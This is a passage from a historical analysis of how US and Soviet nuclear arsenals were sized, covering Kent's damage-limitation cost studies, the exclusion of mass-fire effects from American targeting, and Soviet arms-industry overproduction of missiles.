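Desmond Ball gives more weight to politics. In *Politics and Force Levels*, he argues that the Kennedy administration committed itself to a large buildup before it had worked out how many missiles it needed. He sees the eventual total as a compromise among the White House, the Pentagon, the Air Force and its supporters in Congress. During the campaign, Kennedy had attacked the Republicans over the missile gap and promised a stronger missile force. The election was exceedingly close, according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare*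 (2021). Kennedy would have found it awkward to announce that the gap was false and then buy fewer missiles than his critics expected.

Kennedy may have believed in the gap when he campaigned on it. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 stayed much the same until after the election. He was briefed on the gap, and Day suggests in *Of myths and missiles* that comparing his speeches before and after the briefing could show whether he toned down his claims. But by the time he approved the 1963 budget, he knew the Soviet force was very small.

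A president who buys extra missiles to keep a promise or satisfy Congress is pursuing his own goal. Perfectly obedient officers would have built those missiles too, so they do not count as slack. But Congress had formed its view of the danger partly from leaked Air Force estimates, so when McNamara looked for a number that Congress would accept, the Air Force had already helped determine how high it would be.

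## The attempt to limit damage from a Soviet attack, 1962–1964

McNamara wanted more missiles than retaliation required partly because some might destroy Soviet weapons before those weapons reached American cities. In 1964 a team led by Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working in McNamara's office, calculated what it would cost to save most Americans in a nuclear war and how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to cancel the gain.

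### How damage limitation became policy

The idea predated McNamara's tenure. In 1959, RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* recommended hardening and dispersing American defenses so that they could still limit damage during a war. McNamara adopted a related policy in February 1961, after a briefing on fighting a nuclear war without attacking cities, and explained it to NATO ministers in May 1962. Under the war plan revised that year, only 18 percent of American weapons were aimed at cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

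Air Force leaders had reason to welcome the policy, because they had said since at least 1954 that the United States should try to disarm an enemy rather than depopulate it. The Joint Chiefs were less enthusiastic about restraint. In a paper quoted by the Office of the Historian, they warned that an "overly inhibited" national policy could weaken "the all-important will to win."

McNamara's force papers came to distinguish three goals. The first was assured destruction, the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a surprise attack. The second was damage limitation, and the third was a full first-strike capability, which would leave the Soviet Union almost unable to retaliate. According to a comment on one of these papers, published by the State Department, McNamara thought the third goal would be unattainable in 1969, even with 1,950 Minuteman missiles and $80 billion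 of defenses.

That left damage limitation as the main reason to buy more missiles than assured destruction required. McNamara made this an explicit rule in his December 3, 1964, memorandum to President Johnson, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He wrote that once the United States could assure destruction, it had to justify any further increase in offensive forces by how much the increase would limit damage.

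### Why the requirement had no ceiling

Because every new Soviet launcher was another target, a force meant to limit damage had no natural maximum size. In Kent's first study, the Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964), his team assigned each reliable Minuteman a 60 percent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, so each further missile aimed at the same silo would add less than the one before. Even so, if the Soviets put every missile in its own silo, buying as many as 3.3 reliable American missiles for each Soviet one could make sense.

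In one of the team's examples, the Soviet Union had 500 missiles that the United States could target and 250 that it could not, such as those on submarines. A $28.1 billion program would save 69 percent of the population. It included about 1,000 Minuteman missiles just for attacking Soviet missile sites, as many as McNamara eventually bought for all purposes.

Only shelters and defenses could offset the missiles that the United States could not target. When the team raised the number of these missiles from 100 to 250, the cost of this level of protection rose from $11 billion to $27 billion. The defenses also needed warheads, because interceptors at the time were nuclear-armed, and protecting 30 areas took about 3,900 of them.

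The Soviet Union could also respond by creating more targets. In its second study, the team considered a Soviet missile budget of $12 billion and an American force of about 1,000 reliable warheads. About 400,000 pounds of Soviet payload would survive an American attack if the Soviets bought very large missiles, and about 700,000 pounds if they bought medium-sized ones. By the team's cost formula, buying medium-sized missiles would mean about 590 silos instead of 310. American counterforce weapons therefore gave Soviet planners a reason to build more launchers.

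### Kent's study

Kent worked for Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Brown showed McNamara some of the team's early charts, and McNamara wanted a larger study. In March 1964 McNamara's deputy asked the services what mix of programs would limit damage best at any given cost, and what percentage of Americans would survive at each level of spending. The Army studied missile defense, the Navy studied action against submarines, the Air Force studied missiles and bomber defense, and the Office of Civil Defense studied shelters. Kent's team combined these studies in the Department of Defense's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), dated September 8.

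To compare fallout shelters, missiles and destroyers, the team used the cost of offsetting one more kilopound (a thousand pounds) of Soviet missile payload. If missile defense could offset a kilopound more cheaply than antisubmarine forces, the team moved money to missile defense until the two cost the same at the margin. The team assumed that Soviet planners would know about the defenses and aim their weapons to kill as many people as possible. Kent later explained that assuming a fixed Soviet attack would have made the defenses look better than they were.

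Kent gives this division of the money for saving 70 percent of the population:

| Program | Cost, $ billions |
|---|---|
| Fallout shelters | 5.2 |
| Missile defense | 12.8 |
| Offensive missiles | about 6 |
| Antisubmarine forces | about 1 |
| Bomber defense | about 3 |
| Total | 28 |

Fallout shelters came first in nearly every version of the program because they would save 40 to 60 million people in a wide range of attacks. Offensive missiles usually received only 20 to 30 percent of the money. A planner who cared only about limiting damage would therefore have spent most of the budget on things other than the weapons SAC wanted.

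### The cost ratios

The ratio in the table below is the American cost of limiting damage divided by the Soviet cost of the attacking force. A ratio above one means the United States would have to spend more than the Soviet Union. All costs are in billions of dollars and cover five years of operation.

| Soviet spending on ICBMs / submarines / bombers | Soviet total | U.S. cost, 70% survive | Ratio | U.S. cost, 85% survive | Ratio |
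|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 / 0 | 12 | 13.1 | 1.09 | 25.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 / 9 / 6 | 21 | 16.7 | 0.80 | 32.5 | 1.5 |
| 24 / 0 / 0 | 24 | 31.2 | 1.30 | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| 12 / 16 / 9 | 37 | 31.4 | 0.85 | 51.6 | 1.4 |
| 24 / 16 / 9 | 49 | 47.4 | 0.97 | 77.0 | 1.6 |

The team's standard case was the Soviet force costing $37 billion. Saving 70 percent of Americans would cost $31.4 billion, or 85 cents for each Soviet dollar, which looks reasonable. But if the Soviet Union then spent another $12 billion on ICBMs, for a total of $49 billion, the American cost would rise by $16 billion to $47.4 billion, or $1.33 for each additional Soviet dollar. If the United States wanted to save 85 percent, offsetting the same Soviet increase would cost another $25.4 billion, or about $2.12 for each additional Soviet dollar.

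The average ratio is lower than the marginal one because, in these calculations, submarines and bombers were poor investments for the Soviet Union. A Soviet government trying to defeat the American program would have bought ICBMs instead.

The standard case also favored the United States by assuming that American missiles struck first, while every Soviet silo was still full. If the Soviets fired everything at American cities first, about 14 percent fewer of the population would survive, because the American missiles would hit empty silos. Against the $49 billion Soviet force, a $65 billion American program would save 85 percent of the population if the United States struck first and 66 percent if the Soviets did.

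In his memoir, Kent recalled that the charts shown to McNamara had worse ratios than the published study, about 2 to 1 for saving 70 percent and probably 6 to 1 for saving 90 percent. He explained that the published figures had relied on the official exchange rate between the ruble and the dollar. That explanation seems mistaken, because the study states that it priced Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them, though the team may well have revised its figures for other reasons. The published numbers are enough to support his main point that additional Soviet missiles cost less than the American measures needed to offset them.

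The study's summary concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage "within reasonable costs." The study left McNamara to decide whether the result was worth the money.

### What McNamara did with the result

Kent recalled that McNamara called this a race the United States probably would not win and should avoid. Even if 70 percent of Americans survived, critics would point out that more than 60 million had died. McNamara suggested negotiating a treaty to restrict nationwide missile defenses, which could prepare the way for limits on offensive weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1972.

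The study probably strengthened a view that McNamara already held. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (1963), the budget director, Kermit Gordon, cited a paper from that November in which McNamara made assured destruction the "essential test" of American forces. Gordon used the paper to question whether the country needed more than 950 Minuteman missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine also dates McNamara's change of mind to December 1963, the month before Kent's first study appeared. One reason it gives is that the services, especially the Air Force, could use counterforce to justify larger budgets.

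McNamara's December 1964 memorandum still listed damage limitation as the second objective, after assured destruction, contrary to Kent's claim that it quietly disappeared from McNamara's main strategy paper that year. But McNamara now told Johnson that the Soviet Union could keep the United States from ensuring that more than about 80 percent of its population survived, apparently while spending substantially less than the Americans. He also warned that American missiles would help most if the Soviets waited an hour or more before attacking cities, and that bombers would help only if the Soviets waited at least eight hours.

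McNamara still accepted some spending on damage limitation. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he favored programs that would help in many kinds of war but not all. He rejected the goal of keeping deaths very low whatever the Soviet Union built, because it would be very expensive and "probably infeasible."

### How the services responded

The Air Force's representative on the study, a two-star general, wanted the United States to plan on two warheads for each Soviet silo. To support this, he argued that each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, not 60 percent as Kent assumed. Kent replied that the higher figure weakened the case for a second warhead. If the first destroyed 90 of every 100 silos, the second would destroy only 9 more. At 60 percent, it would destroy 24 more.

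The general complained to LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river." According to Kent, LeMay opened a meeting on the complaint by saying that he intended to demote Kent to colonel. Kent explained the arithmetic and pointed out that he had won something for the Air Force. Alain Enthoven, McNamara's chief systems analyst, had planned on no warheads for Soviet silos because he expected the silos to be empty. Kent had persuaded him and Brown to plan on one for each. LeMay ended the meeting, and Kent kept his rank.

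Kent's conduct is good evidence of faithful service. He risked his career by reporting that limiting damage would be expensive, even though that goal could have justified many Air Force missiles. The main source for these meetings is his 2008 memoir, and his memory of some other details was unreliable. But the two studies confirm that he gave his civilian superiors the figures they needed to refuse the Air Force's requests.

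It may have mattered that Kent worked for Brown at the time. Later in the 1960s, when Kent led the Air Force's own studies office, McNamara's analysts criticized SAC for assigning 200 warheads to a suspected missile defense system near Tallinn, in Estonia. The Air Force chief of staff told Kent to show that SAC was right, while Brown, by then secretary of the Air Force, told him not to produce a whitewash. Kent assumed the worst case and found that five warheads for each of the 40 sites was about right. In his own table, four per site would have done slightly better, with 696 other warheads getting through instead of 694. The last 40 warheads SAC assigned to the system therefore gained nothing, but Kent's defense of SAC's plan ended the inquiry.

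In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*, General Earle Wheeler responded to a draft of McNamara's 1964 memorandum. He accepted that an early attack on cities would kill very large numbers of Americans even if the country spent $30 billion on a balanced program. He still wanted 1,200 Minuteman missiles instead of 1,000, now mainly to preserve American superiority. He also asked for a new interceptor aircraft, progress toward a new bomber and about $200 million to prepare for producing Nike-X, the Army's missile defense system. He thought the recent studies had shown the need for a better balance between offense and defense.

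Wheeler seems to have taken damage limitation seriously, although his requests can look like a list with something for every service. He urged McNamara to seek fallout shelters for the whole population. No service would operate them, and they might save about 22 percent of Americans. He was also willing to retire older missiles, some aircraft and the Navy's radar ships. His case for the extra Minuteman missiles, however, did not depend on damage limitation.

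Some civilians were also reluctant to give up the goal of limiting damage. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, Dean Rusk asked how buying 200 fewer Minuteman missiles would affect damage in Western Europe, since the United States had repeatedly promised its allies to target the Soviet weapons that threatened them. In December 1966, McNamara and the Chiefs still disagreed about missile defense, a new bomber and a new ICBM, according to *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966).

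### Was damage limitation a reasonable aim?

Some analysts at the time thought McNamara's side was giving up too early. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a secret study, argued that the Soviet Union probably would not have a force by 1970 that could defeat American efforts to limit damage. Much of the supposed invulnerability of such a force came from weapons that nobody had yet built or operated.

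Several political scientists have since made a broader case for counterforce. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that American intelligence became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and finding mobile missiles than most outsiders realized. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors have made hardened and hidden forces easier to destroy. On their view, an enemy can lose its ability to retaliate, and a state can reasonably try to reduce that ability. Officers who asked for weapons to do this could have been loyal and sensible, even if the resulting arsenal was far larger than retaliation required.

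Kent's figures give this view some support. Raising survival from 70 to 85 percent in the standard case would have cost about $20 billion and saved some 31 million people, or roughly $640 per life. If the United States raised its spending on offensive missiles from $2 billion to $10 billion, the Soviet Union would have to raise its own from $6 billion to $18 billion to keep the same payload after an attack. The team also calculated that about $14 billion of antisubmarine forces could neutralize most of the Soviet submarine threat, which fits Long and Green's later account. But that estimate assumed fairly noisy submarines that had to come within 1,500 nautical miles of their targets. Quieter submarines with longer-range missiles could make the job more than five times as expensive.

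Charles Glaser has long been skeptical of damage limitation. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), which deals with China, he and Steve Fetter argue that a capable opponent can rebuild its ability to retaliate, and that destroying most of its weapons brings little benefit if the rest can still devastate American cities. They add that the attempt is itself dangerous, because an opponent that fears losing its weapons may use them early in a crisis. Glaser made similar arguments about the Soviet Union in *Analyzing Strategic Nuclear Policy* (1990).

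Glaser's objection is stronger for 1964 than later technology might suggest, because the sensors and accuracy that Lieber and Press describe did not yet exist and the Soviet Union could afford more missiles. Still, he and his opponents disagree about whether a costly and uncertain reduction in deaths is worth pursuing, and an officer could have thought it was for reasons other than protecting a budget.

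Damage limitation is a less convincing explanation for the offensive weapons the United States bought. By Kent's calculations, a government serious about limiting damage would have started with fallout shelters. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles but never carried out a nationwide shelter program.

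## Fire damage left out of target planning

To calculate how many weapons a target list required, American planners estimated how much each weapon would destroy. They counted only blast damage and left out mass fire, in which many separate fires merge and burn a whole area at once. Yet a large weapon exploded over a city would often burn more of it than the blast knocked down.

In *Whole World on Fire*, Stanford researcher Lynn Eden (2003) set out to explain why fire damage was left out. She argues that highly professional organizations can concentrate on what they do well, leave out what they do badly, and end up with a poor picture of the world. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, a collection of declassified documents on the subject, concludes that the omission led the United States to build far more weapons than its military and political aims required.

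### Blast and fire

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), wood-framed houses collapse at just over 5 psi, and 10 to 12 psi probably destroys most buildings. Intense heat from the fireball also ignites curtains, paper and other light materials in its line of sight. The blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and overturning stoves. If enough buildings burn at once, the rising hot air draws in strong winds from all sides.

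As weapons get larger, the range of fire damage grows faster than the range of blast damage. Postol (1986) explains why in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*. Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given overpressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's yield. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so the distance at which it delivers a given energy per square centimeter grows with the square root. A 300-kiloton weapon has about 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By these rules, it would expose about 7 times as much ground to the same overpressure and 20 times as much to the same heat, though haze or cloud would reduce the heat figure.

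Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, she estimates that a mass fire would engulf everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles in tens of minutes.

The blast radius depends on how much damage a planner wants. Postol estimates that a one-megaton explosion produces 5 psi of overpressure at about 4 miles. Blast distance scales with the cube root of yield, so a 300-kiloton explosion would produce the same pressure at about 2.7 miles.

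| Effect of a 300-kiloton weapon | Radius, miles | Area, square miles | Area compared with blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast of 5 psi or more | 2.7 | 23 | 1 |
| Mass fire, low estimate | 3.5 | 38 | 1.7 |
| Mass fire, high estimate | 4.6 | 66 | 2.9 |

These ratios fit Eden's estimate that mass fire doubles the damage, which she calls very conservative. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her larger claim that a firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage. Even twice the distance would mean four times the area. The Pentagon example supports the larger claim only for targets sturdier than a wooden house, because the blast would destroy those over a smaller area.

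### From damage to weapon numbers

Suppose a planner wants to destroy a city of 100 square miles with 300-kiloton weapons. He needs at least five if he counts only blast damage, even if the damaged areas never overlap, but two or three if he includes fire damage.

Leaving out fire damage also affected how many weapons planners assigned to a single target. If a weapon has a 60 percent chance of arriving and then a 60 percent chance of destroying its target by blast, planners need six weapons to reach the usual standard of a 90 percent chance of destruction. If including fire raises the chance of destruction on arrival to 90 percent, they need three. Fire can't reduce the number further in this example, because if planners sent only two weapons, the chance of losing both on the way would be too high.

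Counting fire damage would have only slightly reduced the number of weapons needed against missile silos, which contain little that a fire outside could reach. Fire might ruin an airfield's hangars and fuel stores, but planners also wanted to crater the runways. Leaving fire out therefore probably inflated the requirement for cities and industry more than for other targets, and most of the aim points in SIOP-62 were military. The omission explains even less about the thousands of American weapons meant for battlefields and air defense. Burr's conclusion about overbuilding is thus better supported for the weapons aimed at cities and factories than for the whole stockpile.

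### How planners came to count only blast

The American survey teams that studied Hiroshima and Nagasaki had instructions to measure blast damage. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent the first decades of his career studying blast, later reviewed their reports. Brode (2005) writes in *Book Review on Fire*, a letter to Physics Today, that fire damage annoyed some of the surveyors because it interfered with their measurements. The Cipher Brief reports that fire completely destroyed 63 percent of the damaged buildings in Hiroshima, and blast alone 5 percent.

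By the early 1950s, analysts in Air Force intelligence had developed the Vulnerability Number system, which predicted blast damage to different kinds of targets with considerable accuracy. Engineers refined it with tests in Nevada on houses they had built so that they would not burn. They painted the walls white, hung metal blinds, used asbestos cement shingles on the roofs and left out gas and electricity.

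John Lewis, who began working on weapons tests in 1951, recalls in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* that his colleagues did study ignition, but in separate experiments to keep the effects from interfering with one another. As results from the artificial structures used in these experiments replaced the Japanese data, fire became less important.

Other analysts working for the Air Force knew about the danger. In 1952, three at RAND studied a five-megaton bomb dropped on a city and expected a firestorm as far as four miles from the explosion. They briefed officials up to President Truman. According to Burr, however, RAND's later work tended to reinforce the emphasis on blast.

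### Attempts to count fire

In a February 1957 letter that Burr summarizes, John Morse, an adviser to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that criticized planners for overlooking "bonus" effects. The study concluded that smaller weapons could do the required damage. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had rigorously suppressed it and destroyed every copy. The only bonus effect he mentioned was fallout, so the letter is not direct evidence about fire.

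The objections to SIOP-62 in late 1960 were more specific. Defense Secretary Gates had an aide tell General Power that counting only blast might be raising weapons requirements unrealistically. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the planners had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Admiral Burke thought many firestorms were certain. He also pointed out that some facilities at Hiroshima were too badly damaged to operate and were never repaired, yet would not have met the planners' standard for destruction.

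Power's planning staff answered in a June 1961 study that the spread of fire depended on too many conditions and that firestorms "may or may not occur." As evidence, they said Nagasaki had not had one. Eden disagrees, citing Postol's argument that the city's sloping valley acted like a fireplace and carried the fire uphill.

Brode took up the problem again in the late 1970s. In a 1983 report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, he and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainties such as the weather. During the 1980s he and his colleagues developed a method that would have let planners combine fire and blast predictions. The physicist Peter Zimmerman, drawing on Eden's book, wrote in a 2005 letter to Physics Today that targeting officials asked whether the difference in damage was worth the time and cost, and kept putting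 off a decision for another year.

In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, canceled the research. He told Eden that "fire is gravy" because it only made a devastating attack worse.

Interest in nuclear fire continued. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence* lists a guide to the subject that Brode wrote for another Pentagon agency in 2000 and a talk he gave at a workshop in 2004. But the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* reports that the Defense Department's assessments have still covered only prompt military effects such as blast and local fallout.

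### How predictable is mass fire?

Eden's sharpest technical critic, Zimmerman (2005), objects in a review also titled *Whole World on Fire* that she chose a low explosion, which limits the reach of the blast and makes fire look more important. He got the yield and height in her example wrong and later apologized, but replied that about 5,000 feet would have been the right height for a comparison with Hiroshima. Brode defended 1,500 feet as a sensible choice against the Pentagon, a massive building with several underground levels. The two men were discussing different targets, and the National Academies explain that the best height depends on whether an attacker wants to damage a wide area or destroy one point.

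The objection barely changes the ratios given earlier, because Postol's blast figure is for a higher explosion, equivalent to about 4,300 feet for a 300-kiloton weapon. Zimmerman also agrees with Eden about large weapons. His rule of thumb is that blast is the main effect up to perhaps 100 kilotons and that larger weapons are mainly useful for starting fires. The weapons in the full SIOP-62 attack averaged about 2.4 megatons.

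A more serious difficulty is that too few buildings might catch fire. A common set of criteria for a firestorm requires half the structures in an area to be burning at the same time, at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square meter, and light winds. By Postol's figures, the outer part of Eden's fire zone would receive between 2 and 5 psi. The 1979 congressional report reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* estimates that only about 2 percent of buildings would have serious fires at 2 psi, and 10 percent at 5 psi. If those estimates are right, a mass fire could form there only if the first fires spread and merged.

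The amount of fuel in cities is also uncertain. American residential areas hold about 13 kilograms per square meter, including open ground, and industrial areas hold 44, according to one set of estimates cited by the National Academies. The National Academies committee thought it unlikely that every nuclear explosion would cause a mass fire, and found that models of fire spread often perform poorly. Postol himself called the radius of the fire zone highly uncertain, though he argued that even sprawling American cities could burn with an intensity somewhat comparable to the wartime firestorms. The 40-kilogram threshold rests on weak evidence, because it comes from an estimate for Hiroshima, one of the few firestorms that could be studied. Wind can also drive a large fire through a city that does not meet the criteria.

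So planners could not have counted on Eden's full radius in every attack. But by leaving fire out altogether, they in effect assumed that it would never destroy anything the blast had spared, which hardly anyone in this dispute believes.

### Interest, caution or habit?

SAC benefited from the omission because a higher requirement strengthened its case for more bombers and missiles. The summary of *City on Fire* (Eden 2004) says that by ignoring fire, planners "were able to demand a far larger nuclear arsenal than necessary," which sounds like an accusation. But in her letter *Book Review on Fire*, Eden (2005) writes that she argues vigorously against organizational interests as the explanation. Brode and Lewis, who worked on weapons effects for the government, also denied that there had been a conspiracy.

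The timing suggests that organizational self-interest did not cause the omission. Planners adopted the emphasis on blast in the 1940s, when bombs were scarce and the Air Force had good reason to show how much each one could destroy. State Department officials, who had no weapons to buy, also left out fire. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the department's adviser on atomic energy, explained the effect of an attack on the Soviet Union to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in terms of overpressure. A department briefing that month called blast the primary cause of damage to buildings.

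Self-interest may still help explain why the omission lasted. If the planners' method had left SAC with too few weapons, SAC would probably have looked for the mistake much sooner. The suppression of the 1957 study suggests that somebody in the Pentagon did not want to hear that smaller weapons would be enough, though Morse's letter is weak evidence of a motive.

Planners said they left fire damage out because fire was too unpredictable. Zimmerman partly supports them, because nobody had reliable methods for calculating mass fires before the 1980s. An officer who has to be 90 percent sure of destroying a target can reasonably refuse to count damage that depends on the weather. But planners put numbers on other things they could not measure, such as a bomber's chance of getting through Soviet defenses. They also knew little about fire partly because they had designed their tests to exclude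 it. Brode thought planners could have included fire damage in 1948, 1954 or 1958.

Casualty estimates are a better test of the planners' caution. Leaving out fire is a cautious way to predict whether a target will be destroyed, but a reckless way to predict how many civilians will die. According to Postol, government agencies also based their standard casualty estimates on blast, and including fire might have raised the expected deaths from large weapons in or near cities by two to four times. Cautious officials would have counted fire when estimating casualties and left it out only when predicting damage to targets, but these officials left it out of both calculations.

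That pattern fits Eden's explanation better. In her account, the planners had a method that worked for blast, collected the data it needed and trained people to use it, which made blast seem an even more natural thing to measure. Brode notes that civil engineers who understood how structures respond to shock helped develop the targeting method, but no comparable fire experts took part. Lewis describes a kind of "group-think" among people who had too little time between tests to digest the results.

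Eden's account is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's own past, since American bombers deliberately burned Tokyo in 1945. Zimmerman questions Eden's comparison of the planners with the engineers behind the Titanic and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because those engineers' professions learned quickly from their mistakes, while the targeting agencies did not change for five decades. This may be because a sunken ship or a collapsed bridge exposes an error in public, whereas the planners worked in secret and no nuclear war ever tested their predictions.

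### An error that supervision could miss

Loyal planners who left fire damage out of their calculations could ask for too many weapons without exceeding their orders or hiding anything. Punishing officers for disobedience or cutting the rewards for larger budgets would not correct this shared error. To find it, a president would need advisers who had access to the plans and calculated damage differently.

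Eisenhower briefly had such advisers. By the end of November 1960, both he and Gates knew that the planners were ignoring fire, so the omission was no longer an error everyone shared. On January 20, 1961, his last day in office, Gates wrote to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs about the plan. The planners considered the objection that spring and rejected it, and Gates's successors let them keep the method.

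## The Soviet missile build-up, 1965–1985

Between 1965 and 1986 the Soviet stockpile grew about sevenfold, to 45,000 warheads. In the early 1990s John Hines, a former U.S. Army officer who had analyzed Soviet strategy for the American government, asked retired Soviet generals, missile specialists and party officials how this had happened. Many of them blamed the arms industry. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded that the main cause of the build-up was the industry's effort to keep its designers and factories busy. This is the strongest case for the self-interest explanation in either country.

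### Who decided

Formally, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set policy, and the Defense Council made the main decisions about weapons. Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary from 1964 to 1982, chaired both. The Defense Council had eight to ten regular members and met about three times a year. The General Staff, which planned how the armed forces would fight, had one seat. The heads of the five services did not normally attend.

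Hines's witnesses said that the real decisions came earlier, in bodies close to the arms industry. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, worked out which weapons the country needed, how many, and which factories would make them. The Defense Industry Department of the party's Central Committee organized development and mass production. A special commission on missiles, again under Brezhnev, included the ministers and designers responsible for building them. Boris Strogonov, its secretary, said that the Defense Council approved the commission's decisions as a formality and never changed them.

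Dmitri Ustinov was the most powerful person in this system. By 1969 he supervised the arms industry as a party secretary, and in 1976 he also became minister of defense, so the industry's chief supporter now ran the ministry that bought its weapons. That year the ministry took control of the weapons-ordering directorate from the General Staff, and the VPK began to receive money directly. General Makhmut Gareev told Hines that the military felt it had "been taken over by the enemy." Another General Staff officer, Andrian Danilevich, recalled that the previous minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, had resisted pressure to accept unfinished weapons, while Ustinov would scold the industrialists and then give in.

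### Missiles that nobody had ordered

Efim Liuboshits, an analyst, had spent over 30 years at the research institute of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operated the ICBMs. In July 1991 he wrote about the surplus in the newspaper *Krasnaia Zvezda*. Hines cites his claim that industry had delivered missiles that the Defense Ministry had not ordered. Studies in 1979 had found ten times as many missiles in storage as alert duty required.

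Liuboshits was probably comparing the stock of spares with the number of spares needed, or writing about certain types only. The figure can't mean ten stored missiles for every silo, because the Soviet Union had about 1,400 ICBM silos and that would be 14,000 missiles. Aleksei Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had headed the Rocket Forces' technical committee, put Soviet output from 1969 on at no more than 570 missiles a year, or about 6,000 in a decade.

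Vitalii Kataev, a senior official in the Defense Industry Department, described a similar surplus of submarine missiles. By his account, one and a half sets of missiles for each submarine would have been plenty, but at various times the navy had four or five sets, and eight for some types. When he showed his superiors evidence of waste, they told him not to concern himself with it.

Kataev also told Hines that Aleksandr Makarov, the director of a large missile factory, had visited Ustinov and asked the minister to take a few dozen more missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" Makarov replied, and Ustinov took the missiles.

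The Soviet Union also built many kinds of missile for the same job. General Nikolai Kravets, who had worked on missile procurement for 30 years, complained that the country had 12 types of ICBM in service at once, while the United States had three. Rival designers' competing missiles all went into production. Kalashnikov repeatedly proposed cutting the number of types to two or three, but Ustinov refused because he was worried about unemployment.

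Documents from the time partly support Kravets's number. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used records kept by Kataev to list the ICBM force year by year. His list shows about a dozen versions in 1979. They belonged to six basic designs, still twice the American number, and several were old models being retired or upgrades just entering service.

Most of this evidence concerns missiles, however, and a spare missile in a warehouse does not necessarily have a warhead. The number of deployed ICBMs stayed at about 1,400 between 1976 and 1990, regardless of how many the factories made. The surplus therefore shows that the industry could make the state buy missiles it didn't need, but does little to explain the 45,000 warheads.

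Kalashnikov's one complaint about warheads concerned short-range battlefield missiles. He had argued on a Defense Ministry council that putting nuclear warheads on them was a grave mistake, and he said he had failed because industry dictated what the armed forces bought. Hines also found that the General Staff had generally opposed deploying these missiles. If Kalashnikov and Hines were right, industry's influence added warheads that were not needed for retaliation against the United States.

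Makarov did not deceive anyone either, since he gave his real reason and Ustinov knew the missiles were unnecessary. A government may reasonably want to keep people in work, and if the Politburo had chosen to do so by building missiles, Ustinov would have been carrying out its wishes. But nobody told Hines that the Politburo had made such a choice. Ustinov seems to have made it himself, on behalf of an industry he was supposed to control.

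### The meeting near Yalta

In July 1969 the Defense Council held an enlarged meeting near Yalta. Kravets said the meeting was meant to bring weapons production under central direction, because each service had been pushing for its own systems without any overall plan. The leaders had to choose between two new missiles with several warheads each, but they ended up building both.

The dispute had begun over the strength of missile silos. In 1970 about 1,200 Soviet ICBMs stood in silos that could withstand at most about 30 psi of overpressure, while American Minuteman silos could withstand roughly 280. Iurii Mozzhorin, who directed the missile ministry's main research institute, had been asking for stronger silos since 1966. Defense Ministry officials answered that they could launch the missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived, and that the money would buy more missiles instead. When one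 of them reported that the savings had already paid for 72 missiles, Mozzhorin replied that they could have bought even more by building the silos of wood.

The VPK and Ustinov, acting on the Defense Ministry's instructions, had asked two design bureaus to develop the new missile because it was so important. Paying for two designs was a sensible precaution at that stage. Vladimir Chelomei's missile, which NATO called the SS-19, had six warheads. Mikhail Yangel's, the SS-17, had four but was more likely to survive an attack.

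Igor Illarionov, Ustinov's aide, took notes at the meeting and later described it to Hines. About 50 to 60 ministers, officers, designers and scientists attended. After the two designers spoke, Mozzhorin compared the missiles in detail and recommended Yangel's. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, said that the choice depended on strategy. He argued that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter the United States, though some people still hoped to destroy the enemy in a single blow. Ustinov and the VPK's chairman agreed with him. Grechko and most of the officers preferred Chelomei's missile, which carried more warheads, and so did Sergei Afanas'ev, the minister whose factories would build whichever missile was chosen.

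Brezhnev called a break and asked Ustinov and Grechko, loudly, why they had not settled the matter beforehand. They said they had tried. During the break, a general complained to Brezhnev that industrialists had begun to dictate which weapons the military should buy. When the meeting resumed, the leaders sent the decision back for redrafting.

Keldysh and Ustinov wrote most of the new draft. It set requirements for missiles that could survive an attack, which Illarionov called practically a military doctrine, and put both missiles into production. When an official brought the document to Grechko's country house for his signature, Grechko left by the back door and stayed away for several hours, but he eventually signed.

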